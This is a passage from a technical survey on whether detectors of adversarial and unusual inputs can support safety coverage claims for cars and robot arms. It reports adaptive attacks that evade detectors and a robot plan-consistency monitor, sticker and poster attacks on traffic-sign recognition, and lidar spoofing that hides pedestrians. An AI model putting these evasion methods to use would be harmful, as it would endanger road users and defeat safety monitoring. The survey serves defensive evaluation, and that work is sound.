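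### Out-of-distribution detectors

Most out-of-distribution detectors are designed to catch unusual inputs such as fog or stray animals, not attacks. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 of them against adversarial inputs and found that most earlier studies had neglected the subject. It puts resistance to adaptive attacks last on its roadmap and does not treat it as the ultimate goal for these detectors. That view is defensible, but it means the detectors' published detection rates shouldn't be used in an argument about attackers.

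*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks on the detector from attacks on the model behind it. An attack on the detector can make it miss out-of-distribution inputs or flag in-distribution ones.

The attacker makes an unusual input look familiar by altering it until the detector's score falls into the normal range. In the braking example, they might add a pattern to an odd object that would otherwise trigger the alarm. Researchers have measured this attack more often than any other. *RODEO* (2025) presents an outlier detector built to resist it. In its tests, the detector learned one CIFAR-10 class at a time and had to recognise everything else as foreign. The average AUC was 87.4% on unaltered images and 69.3% under a strong set of attacks. For the weakest class, which an attacker would choose if they could, the AUC fell from 74.0%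 to 53.6%, barely better than guessing.

An attacker can also make a familiar input trigger a false alarm. This doesn't reduce diagnostic coverage, which ignores false alarms, but it can still do harm. The attacker could make the car in the example fall back on radar and slow down whenever they wanted. After enough complaints, the manufacturer might raise the alarm threshold, and more real dangers would go undetected.

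Finally, the attacker can choose a dangerous input that is not unusual, such as an image with tiny adversarial changes. According to *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), such images should count as in-distribution because they still show the same familiar things. The paper tested attacks on the image model that changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, and the detectors rarely flagged them. The attacker may not need to alter anything. Karunanayake and colleagues cite the fatal 2016 Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in which the car's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. No attacker was involved, but someone could arrange a similar scene using ordinary objects like a trailer.

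Better out-of-distribution detection would not help with such a scene, because a detector that does not flag a familiar scene is working correctly, even if the model is about to make a fatal mistake. The usual benchmark uses unaltered images from another dataset, so it tests detection only of unusual inputs that arrive by chance. The table compares this benchmark with one that adds attacks on the detector.

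| What the attacker does | Usual benchmark | Benchmark with attacks on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an unusual input look familiar | Not tested | Tested, for the permitted changes |
| Makes a familiar input trigger alarms | Accidental false alarms only | Tested if the attacks run in both directions |
| Chooses a dangerous scene that is not unusual | Not tested | Not tested |

### Image detectors in 2026

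In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far published a comparison of four standard detectors and a new one. The standard detectors use the model's confidence, a related score called energy, the Mahalanobis distance, and a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. The new detector is a second neural network, the verifier, which takes the image as input and scores how well it fits the class the model predicted. During training, the researchers repeatedly exposed the verifier to new attacks that targeted both it and the model.

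The table shows detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate when the attacker knows the detector. The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photos of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photos of ten kinds of object). Each result is an average over three training runs and covers 1,000 attacked images that fooled the model. In the first two rows, each pixel value could change by at most 8/255. In the last row, the total distance could be at most 3.0, with no separate limit for each pixel.

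| Detector and permitted change | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the four standard detectors, 8/255 per pixel value | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Verifier, 8/255 per pixel value | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier, total distance of 3.0 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The verifier is an improvement, and its results hardly changed under two other attacks that were not used in its training but had the same limit on how much each pixel value could change. The improvement depends on the adaptive training. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, leaving that training out raised the share of attacked images that got past the verifier from 53.8% to 99.8%.

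Detection is still far from a level a safety engineer could use. With the limit the detector was trained for, detection stayed below 60%, the lowest band for diagnostic coverage. At a 1% false alarm rate, it was only 22% to 29%. With a limit on the total distance, the detector caught less than 3% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, fewer than an alarm that went off at random for 5% of images would catch.

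The figure for STL-10 may be high because its images are larger. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows the attacker more total change than the verifier was trained on. An STL-10 image normally has nine times as many pixels, so the same change moves it about 5.2, and a limit of 3.0 is comparatively tight. If this explanation is right, the 62% reflects the size of the images more than the verifier's ability to handle a new kind of attack.

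Defenders can train a detector against the attacks they expect, but an attacker who wants to cause a crash will not keep to the pixel changes permitted in the test. This is a serious problem for a coverage claim, because no list of permitted pixel changes obviously matches what a person can do to a road.

### Driving and robots

Evaluations on driving systems often leave out the attacker who knows the detector. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for attacks that inject false signals into a car's camera. It tests the detector on a simulated car that reacts to its camera input, which is more realistic than classifying a fixed set of images. But the test assumes that the attacker does not know about the detector. *AD²* argues that an adaptive attack would need very precise acoustic or electromagnetic patterns, which interference would make difficult to achieve. This may well be right, but the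 argument concerns the attacker's equipment, and the measured detection rate is not evidence for or against it.

*EvoEye* (2026) searches for blind spots in its own monitor, which predicts collisions from the internal signals of Baidu's Apollo driving software. It uses the monitor's mistakes to choose which simulated drives to run next, then retrains the monitor on the results. At 5% false alarms, its detection rate was 30 to 38 percentage points higher than the best alternative's in highway and urban scenes. The process resembles the 25 rounds of retraining by Hosseini and colleagues, but *EvoEye* deals with ordinary traffic, which doesn't change in response to retraining. An attacker would respond to each closed blind spot by using the remaining ones more often.

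*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested a monitor on simulated robot arms whose control models receive camera images and a written instruction. One of these models writes out a plan before it acts, so the monitor can check whether the action fits the plan. The monitor achieved an AUC of 99.6% against naive corruption, but only 49.3%, no better than chance, against an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the monitor. The corrupted image influences both the plan and the action, so an attacker can make the two agree.

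Trinh and colleagues also measured whether a monitor would help the robot complete its tasks. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 cut the planning model's success rate from 93.0% to 49.8%. They combined the plan check with a second monitor that looked for abnormal movements, and tried different weightings of the two. Under this type of attack, no weighting raised the success rate above that of the undefended robot. They think a future defence must do better than this, but they don't claim that this is impossible.

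*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from using information that doesn't come from the camera. The defence uses readings from a robot arm's joint sensors and the camera's position to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the control model's inner activity to find where the model locates the arm, and raises an alarm if the two places are too far apart.

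The attacks in this study are patches that someone could print and place in the robot's view. On one control model, seven such patches cut the success rate to 10% or less on every group of tasks. They worked by hiding the robot's arm from the model or by looking like a second arm. Wang and colleagues then tried two adaptive attacks, one that left the arm's features intact and one that directly reduced the mismatch. Both made the patches less effective.

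This is a better outcome than a high detection rate alone, because the attacker must do less damage to avoid the alarm. The second condition conflicts with the first here, whereas with most image detectors the attacker can meet both with almost no sacrifice. The result is limited because Wang and colleagues designed both the defence and the adaptive attacks. The check also covers only the arm, so a patch that made the model misjudge the position of a cup without changing its view of the arm would cause no mismatch.

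A similar check in a car would compare the camera with lidar, but an attacker at the roadside can reach both. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that sends matching false signals to the camera and the lidar, so that both show the same nonexistent object. The attacker has to keep the two signals synchronised while the car moves, which is difficult in practice. Even a mismatch between the sensors may not reveal an attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to create false lidar objects that don't appear in the camera image. Similar mismatches sometimes occur without an attack, so software that treated every one as an attack would raise many false alarms. The joint sensors inside a robot arm are a better reference because a patch in front of the camera cannot change their readings.

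## Can detection of attacks be proved?

Attack tests give only an upper limit on worst-case coverage. For a lower limit, a defender needs a certified guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the detector's verdict holds for every permitted change to an input. Researchers have produced such proofs for a few input detectors, but the proofs cover only small changes, and the detection rates they guarantee are low unless the designer accepts a great many false alarms.

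### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ to an image can build a classifier that withstands changes of size $\epsilon/2$. The gap in difficulty between detecting an attack and classifying the image correctly is therefore smaller than it seems.

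In this proof, a detector is a model that either labels an image or rejects it. It withstands changes of size $\epsilon$ around a genuine image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects. The new classifier receives an image $\hat{x}$, which an attacker may have altered, and takes two steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
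2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for an image $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of $x'$.

Suppose the attacker moved $\hat{x}$ no more than $\epsilon/2$ away from $x$. The search always has something to find, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. The search may come across a different image $x'$ first, but by the triangle inequality

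$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon .$$

The detector withstands changes up to $\epsilon$ and has accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct. A label returned in the first step is correct for the same reason.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. The 7-bit code in the checksum example always detects two flipped bits, so a receiver that looks for the nearest codeword can correct one.

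The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. The second step requires searching a space with thousands of dimensions, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for a neural network in a reasonable time. A good detector might therefore exist even if nobody can build an equally good classifier that runs in practice.

Tramèr uses the theorem as a plausibility check instead. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, only more computing time for each image. As far as anyone knows, a lack of computing time is not what limits robust classifiers. Training on attacked images can already reach 100% accuracy on the attacked *training* images of CIFAR-10, but accuracy falls on new images, which suggests a shortage of data. A claim to detect changes of size $\epsilon$ should therefore be about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly under changes of size $\epsilon/2$, a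 task with a long record of results.

### Fourteen detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Most papers reported only a false alarm rate and a miss rate, so he subtracted both, along with the model's ordinary error rate, from 100% to get the minimum accuracy they implied. For example, Raghuram and colleagues published a detector in 2021 with 20% false alarms, 19% misses and a model that was wrong on 5% of ordinary images. That implies a classifier with at least 56% accuracy at half the distance, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

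Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known, often by a wide margin. The table gives three results for CIFAR-10. The last column dates from 2021, so anyone checking a new claim should compare it with the best current classifier.

| Detector | Permitted change | Implied accuracy at half the change | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | Total distance of 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
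| Mahalanobis distance | 20/255 per pixel value | At least 81% | 59% |
| Noise test by Roth and colleagues | 8/255 per pixel value | At least 66% | 79% |

Raghuram and colleagues also claimed good detection on handwritten digits, for changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could often replace the image with one of a different digit.

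The claims were inflated mainly because most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr treated those results as estimates of the worst case, which is a little harsh on researchers who claimed only to catch the attacks they had tried. But it is the right reading for anyone using the figures in a safety argument.

Passing the check proves very little. The noise test was one of the two detectors that passed, yet Hosseini and colleagues had already cut its detection rate to 2.2% with changes of the same size. A claim can also pass easily because it is modest. The verifier by Vashagh and Razavi-Far caught 38.8% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 5% false alarms. By Tramèr's formula, this implies a classifier with no more than 34% accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% that classifiers had reached by 2021.

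The check also needs a stated limit on the size of the change, which Karkar and colleagues did not give for their 85%, and a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a sticker or patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, violates this inequality, so the theorem does not apply to one of the more realistic attacks on a camera.

### Proving that every small attack raises an alarm

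A simple detector can catch every change of at most $\epsilon$ that alters the model's answer, whatever image the attacker started from. It accepts an image only if it can prove that the model gives the same answer for every image within $\epsilon$ of it, and otherwise raises an alarm. If an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat{x}$ by no more than $\epsilon$ and the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the proof also covers $x$, so the model must give both images the same answer.

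This is worst-case coverage of 100% against a stated attacker. But with one of the best certified classifiers from 2020, the model's answer was both correct and provably stable under perturbations of up to 8/255 for only 33% of CIFAR-10 test images. Even with no attack, the detector would reject the other 67% or let a wrong answer through.

By the converse of Tramèr's theorem, checking a radius of $\epsilon/2$ is enough if the genuine image also passes the check, because the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ lies within both radii and the classifier cannot give it two labels. The same classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so it yields a detector with a guarantee for 39% of images at 8/255. A purpose-built certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues reached 37%, close to what the theorem predicts.

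*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) offers a newer guarantee of this kind. Its detector provably refuses every adversarial input within a limit on total distance, though it too raises false alarms on clean inputs. The paper contrasts this with an earlier framework by Shumailov and colleagues, which certifies that every *flagged* input is adversarial but may miss some attacks. That guarantee is useful where false alarms cause serious problems, but it does not support a coverage claim.

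These guarantees cover only alterations. A detector of this kind would still accept the image of the white trailer against a bright sky if the model gave the same wrong answer for all similar images.

### Interval bound propagation

A second line of work tries to prove that no permitted change can make an unusual input look familiar to the detector.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, did this with a method called interval bound propagation. Instead of one number for each pixel, the method feeds a range of numbers through the network and works out the range of possible outputs. Let $l$ and $u$ be the lowest and highest values that can enter a layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$. The highest value that can leave it is at most

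$$u_{\text{next}} = \sigma\left(W^{+}u + W^{-}l + b\right),$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights, $W^{-}$ contains the negative ones, and $\sigma$ replaces negative results with zero. Swapping $u$ and $l$ gives the lowest value.

Take a toy detector with two pixels, $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.2$. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 0.5),$$

and its familiarity score is $h_1 - h_2$. For this image, $h_1 = 0.4$ and $h_2 = 0.3$, so the score is 0.1. The detector raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold.

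Now let an attacker change each pixel by up to 0.1:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Score | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The score is highest when $h_1$ is highest and $h_2$ is lowest, which gives $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. If the threshold is 0.6, these few additions prove that no permitted change can silence the alarm.

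The bound of 0.5 is valid but higher than the true maximum of 0.3, because reaching 0.5 would require $x_1$ to be 0.7 for $h_1$ and 0.5 for $h_2$ at the same time. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would catch every permitted change, but this method couldn't prove it. With a threshold of 0.2, the attacker could evade the detector.

The bounds get looser with each layer, so they are usually useless for an ordinary deep network. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made the bound part of the training. Their method, GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), trains a classifier to keep its highest possible confidence low around a large collection of unrelated images, so that low confidence can serve as the alarm.

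They measured success with a guaranteed AUC, the lowest AUC that the proof allows after the worst permitted changes to the unusual images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the test images came from datasets that the network had not seen in training:

- **House numbers (SVHN), changes up to 0.03.** The guaranteed AUC was 97% to 99% against three sets of photos.
- **Handwritten digits (MNIST), changes up to 0.3.** It was 99.4% against greyscale photos but only 3.3% against handwritten letters, which look much more like digits.
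- **Photos of objects (CIFAR-10), changes up to 0.01.** For the version with the best compromise between ordinary and guaranteed detection, it was 38% to 55% against three sets of other images.

Detection guarantees are strong where unusual inputs look nothing like ordinary ones. They are likely to be weaker for a road camera, because an odd object on a road still appears in an otherwise normal street scene.

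### Adding a guarantee without losing accuracy

GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits accuracy. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, set out to keep the accuracy and ordinary detection performance of a modern classifier and add a guarantee on top. Their system, ProoD, pairs an ordinary classifier with a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is of a familiar kind. Only the discriminator has to be provable. The system mixes the two so that, with $K$ classes,

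$$\text{confidence}(x) \le \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\, q(x).$$

With ten classes and a proof that $q$ stays below 0.3 for every permitted change, the system's confidence cannot exceed 0.37, even if an attacker raises the classifier's own confidence to 100%.

On CIFAR-10, ProoD classified 95.0% of images correctly, about the same as a comparable model without guarantees. For changes of up to 0.01, its guaranteed AUC was 46% to 58% against three sets of real images. On larger photos of nine kinds of animal, it was 58% to 67% against flowers, aircraft and cars. Meinke and colleagues also attacked ProoD, and in every case lowered its AUC to within 1.4 percentage points of the guaranteed figure. A better proof could therefore raise the guarantees by at most 1.4 points, and any larger improvement would require a better detector.

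The same attacks show why a proof is worth having. Two earlier detectors, ATOM and ACET, had nearly perfect reported AUCs under attacks of up to 8/255. Meinke and colleagues reduced the AUC of the published CIFAR-10 version of ATOM to between 9% and 40% on four test sets, using changes less than a third as large.

### From certificate to coverage floor

A safety engineer needs a detection rate at a fixed threshold, which an AUC does not give. The conversion is simple. Take a sample of unusual inputs, compute the bound for each one, and count those for which the alarm provably sounds under every permitted change. Their share is a certified coverage floor. Let $d(x')$ be the probability of an alarm, as before, and let $B(x)$ be the set of permitted changes to $x$. The floor is a lower limit on

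$$C_{\text{certified}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\min_{x' \in B(x)} d(x')\right].$$

This quantity lies between average and worst-case coverage. It takes the minimum over the attacker's changes but still averages over the starting inputs.

Meinke and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation in an appendix. The table converts them into detection rates for a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images and for changes of up to 0.01.

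| Ordinary images | Unusual images | ProoD, unaltered | ProoD, floor | Discriminator alone, unaltered | Discriminator alone, floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 52.0% | 0.1% | 16.1% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.9% | 0% | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 100% | 0% | 23.3% | 14.7% |
| Animals | Flowers | 81.5% | 0% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| Animals | Aircraft | 99.5% | 0% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
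| Animals | Cars | 100% | 0% | 48.3% | 36.3% |

The complete system has a respectable guaranteed AUC, but its guaranteed detection rate is practically zero at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary images. The AUC covers all thresholds, including ones that would reject a large share of ordinary images. At the 95% threshold, the system flags an image only when its confidence is quite low, and the proven maximum confidence is almost never that low. ProoD's designers also shifted the discriminator towards answering "familiar" to protect ordinary detection, which raised the proven maximum further.

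The discriminator alone has a floor of up to 36%, but it detects poorly when there is no attack. Nobody would choose it for a car over the complete system, which catches every unaltered image of a car or a classroom. Running both and raising an alarm if either does would keep the floor and the good ordinary performance, but their combined false alarms could reach 10% of ordinary images. All of these floors are well below 60%, the threshold for the lowest band of diagnostic coverage.

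### Smoothing

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, wanted a guarantee that works for any classifier without special training. They add random noise to an image many times and average the model's confidence over the noisy copies. Small changes to the image get lost in the noise, so the average can only change gradually. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a change of total distance $r$ raises the average confidence by at most

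$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot \frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.12$, as in their tests, moving an image a distance of 0.05 can raise the confidence by at most 0.33. But changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01 moves it about 0.55, and the formula then allows an increase of 3.7. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so smoothing at this noise level gives no useful guarantee for the changes that GOOD and ProoD deal with.

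Their full system, DISTRO, puts a denoising network in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's discriminator. The table shows averages over several sets of unusual inputs, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, input changes of up to 0.01 and a 5% false alarm rate.

| System | Detection under the attacks tried | Certified floor |
|---|---|---|
| GOOD | 52.5% | 27.6% |
| ProoD | 13.5% | 0% |
| DISTRO | 65.4% | 0% |

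DISTRO resisted the attacks best but had no proven minimum, so its true worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 65%. Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so 65% may be too high.

They also report guaranteed figures based on smoothing, including an AUC of 89% on CIFAR-10 and a detection rate of 32%. These figures aren't true floors, because they include certificates for any distance above zero. Images for which the method produced no bound are also given zero confidence, so an unusual image without a proof counts as detected. One entry in a second comparison is plainly wrong, since it lists a retrained ATOM as guaranteed to miss nothing under changes that made it miss 52% of inputs in an actual attack.

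Smoothing also requires a lot of computation. The guarantee applies to the averaged model, so the car would have to run that model on the road. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 images a second would require 300,000 evaluations a second.

### What the attacker can still choose

The discriminator's floor of 34.8% for flowers means that for about one flower photo in three, no permitted change will prevent detection. The attacker can use one of the others. In the attacks by Meinke and colleagues, the discriminator missed 65.0% of the flower photos, against a proven maximum of 65.2%. An attacker with their own copy of the discriminator would need to test about 1.5 photos, on average, to find one that works. Meinke and colleagues considered a measure that takes the worst case over starting images as well as over changes to them,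 but dropped it because a single bad image would bring it close to zero.

A floor is more useful against an attacker who cannot choose the scene, such as malicious software that can add a faint disturbance to the camera signal but cannot control the traffic the camera sees. For one randomly timed attempt, the floor is a valid detection rate. It is not valid for an attacker who can wait for a favourable scene, because waiting is a way of choosing the scene.

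The flower figure also has the usual sampling limits. It comes from 400 photos, so its 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 40%, and it applies only to flower photos like those in the dataset. A similar figure for odd objects on roads would require a representative sample, which Kläs and colleagues consider unobtainable.

The proof also doesn't cover changes beyond its bound. A limit of 0.01 allows each pixel value to move by about 2.5 steps out of 255. A sticker or a shadow changes a few pixels by far more than that. Engineers can recompute the certificate for a larger limit, but the guarantee weakens. At 8/255, the discriminator's guaranteed AUC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 57% to 44%.

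The guarantees in GOOD and ProoD also cover only attacks that start from unusual images. If an attacker makes a small but dangerous change to an image of an ordinary street scene, neither system guarantees an alarm.

### Detectors that recalibrate themselves

All the detectors described so far stay fixed after training, but ordinary inputs change as seasons pass and cameras age. Some newer detectors therefore keep learning while in use. They store unusual-looking inputs in a memory bank and compare later inputs with them.

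Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows how this goes wrong. If the detector always adds the most unusual-looking inputs of each batch to its bank, it adds ordinary inputs whenever a batch contains nothing unusual. Later ordinary inputs resemble these, so they look suspicious and the detector adds them too. In tests on 96 combinations of model and data, where unusual inputs arrived in bursts and made up 1% of the total, more than 90% of the bank soon consisted of ordinary inputs.

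To fix this, Balachandran judges every candidate against a frozen reserve of ordinary examples collected before deployment, never against the bank. The detector ranks a new input's suspicion score among those of the reserve. With 99 examples in the reserve and a target of 10% false alarms, it raises an alarm if the new score is among the ten highest of the 100. An ordinary input is equally likely to land at any rank, so it triggers a false alarm with a probability of 10%.

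This leads to two guarantees:

- **False alarms.** The probability that an ordinary input triggers an alarm stays at or below the chosen level.
- **Wrong admissions.** The average number of ordinary inputs that enter the bank has a fixed limit, which in the tested configuration was 0.62 for each batch of 64 inputs.

Both guarantees hold against an adversary who knows the code, the reserve and the full history, and who decides how many contaminating inputs to send, when to send them and what they contain. The proof works because both errors concern ordinary inputs, which this adversary does not make. The ordinary inputs must be statistically interchangeable with the reserve, so the guarantees fail if the adversary can alter those inputs or if the inputs drift away from the reserve.

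Neither guarantee limits missed attacks, the error that diagnostic coverage measures. Balachandran tested this by moving the internal features of each contaminating input partway towards the nearest example in the reserve.

| Share of the distance moved | False alarms | Contaminating inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

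The false alarm guarantee still held, but the detection rate fell to almost zero. A real attacker would also have to find an input that produces these features, which the test did not require.

Drift needs a separate remedy. Detectors calibrated on training data had a false alarm rate of 19.4% in the tests, nearly twice the target. A second procedure resets the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs, which may include contaminating ones. It keeps the false alarm rate below the target with high probability, whatever the contaminating inputs look like. This guarantee requires that their share stays within the designer's upper limit and that the recent inputs are independent draws from the same mixture.

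Balachandran also proves a limit on the share of attacks that any procedure can catch without labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 inputs are attacks made to look like the most suspicious tenth of ordinary inputs. The other 950 inputs include 95 that belong to that tenth, so 145 inputs look alike. The procedure cannot distinguish this from a harmless drift in which all 1,000 inputs are ordinary, and in that case it is allowed to flag only 100. It can therefore flag at most 100 of the 145, and on average it catches no more than 69% of the attacks. If attacks make up a tenth of all inputs, the limit falls to 53%. Correct labels would distinguish the two situations, but someone has to inspect the inputs to provide them.

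## How much do an attacker's practical limits help the defender?

The lowest detection rates so far come from attackers who had a copy of the detector, plenty of computing time and control over every pixel. A roadside attacker may have only a poster or a laser, may never have seen the car's software, and may get only one chance. Defenders of coverage figures often reply that these limits make the laboratory results irrelevant.

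The reply has some merit, because an attack fails if the attacker cannot find or produce an input that the diagnostics miss. But a coverage claim also needs a figure for how often the limit will stop an attack chosen with that limit in mind.

### Printed attacks on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether printed attacks from research papers work on commercially sold cars. They used four recent car models from best-selling US brands and tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs with stickers. Three attack methods, each prepared on two public image models, gave 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving past the sign at about 8 km/h.

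Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, so the overall success rate was 6.7%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against research models that the attacker had not used to prepare the attacks.

This is the best evidence that practical limits matter, but the 6.7% is an average over cars and attacks. Both successful attacks were against stop sign recognition in the same car, and an attacker who chose that car and either attack would have succeeded on all three drives. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%.

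Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it had been visible for one second, even if the testers then hid it for a minute, which partly explains the failures. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it, whereas an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. Suppose there are 20 such moments and, for simplicity, that they are independent. An attack that works 95% of the time at each moment hides the sign on only 36% of drives, while one that works 5% of the time at each moment creates a false sign on 64%.

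In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to design 60 cm posters that resemble street art or advertisements but that software classifies as road signs. They filmed the posters from up to 30 metres away, at different angles and in sun, cloud and darkness, and the attack succeeded against an open-source model in 83.3% of frames. The rate ranged from 47.8% for a false stop sign at night to 98.8% for a false 5 km/h limit under cloud. On two production cars, with ten drives per scenario, the attack succeeded 97% of the time.

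A false 5 km/h limit could make a car brake hard on a motorway. But the dangerous failure in the braking example is a missed obstacle, so the attempts to hide signs are the closer comparison.

An input detector also benefits from examining many frames, since an attacker's object has to avoid triggering it from every distance and angle as the car approaches. But more frames also mean more chances for a false alarm. Over a three-second approach at 30 frames a second, a detector with 1% false alarms per frame would sound at least once on about 60% of ordinary approaches, if frames were independent. The designer would have to require several alarms before the car reacts, which would remove some of the defender's advantage.

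### Lasers at driving speed

Attackers can also fire a laser at a car's lidar to overwrite its readings. Until recently, researchers had shown this only at 5 km/h or less and from no more than 15 metres away, so it was reasonable to doubt that it would work on a road. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a roadside device that finds the lidar with an infrared camera, follows it with a motor and fires from up to 110 metres away. They used it to hide a pedestrian from an approaching car, with four drives at each of six speeds.

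The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian when the car was travelling at 60 km/h, compared with drives without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
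| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so the attack on the first lidar lasted long enough to cause a collision. The result for the second lidar is less clear because, at 20 to 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. In a separate test at no more than 5 km/h, a vehicle running the open-source driving software Autoware failed under attack to detect an inflatable car and drove into it.

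The attack still depends on circumstances. The high-speed tests took place on a straight, flat road, and the attackers knew the height of the lidar. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, hiding an object from the lidar could lead to a collision only if the attack is nearly continuous and the car relies on its lidar more than on its other sensors.

But an attacker can look for a place where the circumstances are right. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) calculates where a car that finds its position by lidar is most vulnerable. In tests on real vehicles, its attack caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three positioning methods tried. A detector that examines camera images would have nothing to flag. The equipment can also be simple. The mirrors in *Seeing is Deceiving* can make real objects disappear from lidar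 data without any electronics.

Road tests can therefore support the claim that a particular attack failed on a particular car in particular conditions, but not a lasting limit on what attackers can do. A safety argument that relied on nobody having spoofed a lidar above 5 km/h would have failed as soon as Sato and colleagues published their results.

### Keeping the detector secret

Some attacks transfer from a substitute model to the real one much better than others. Ma and colleagues compared their method with an older one from 2019 in 1,000 simulated scenes, using eight models that recognise stop signs.

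| Attack | Success on the model used to prepare it | Average success on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 98.6% | 5.4% |
| Newer method | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Keeping the model secret would have stopped almost all the older attacks but would have made no difference, on average, to the newer ones. The models were equally secret in both cases, so a defender cannot measure the value of secrecy once and rely on the result.

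How well an attack transfers between research models is also a poor guide to how well it transfers to real cars. Of the three methods that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, the one with the best published transfer rate (89.8%) failed on every car, while the one with the worst (18.9%) produced one of the two successes. This uncertainty hinders attackers, but defenders can't tell in advance which attack will work either.

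Attackers can find out by experiment whether an attack works. The researchers borrowed or rented the cars and checked the display to see whether each car had recognised the sign. They needed 90 test drives to find two attacks that worked. An input detector's alarm might not appear on a display, but in the braking example it makes the car slow down, which is just as easy to see.

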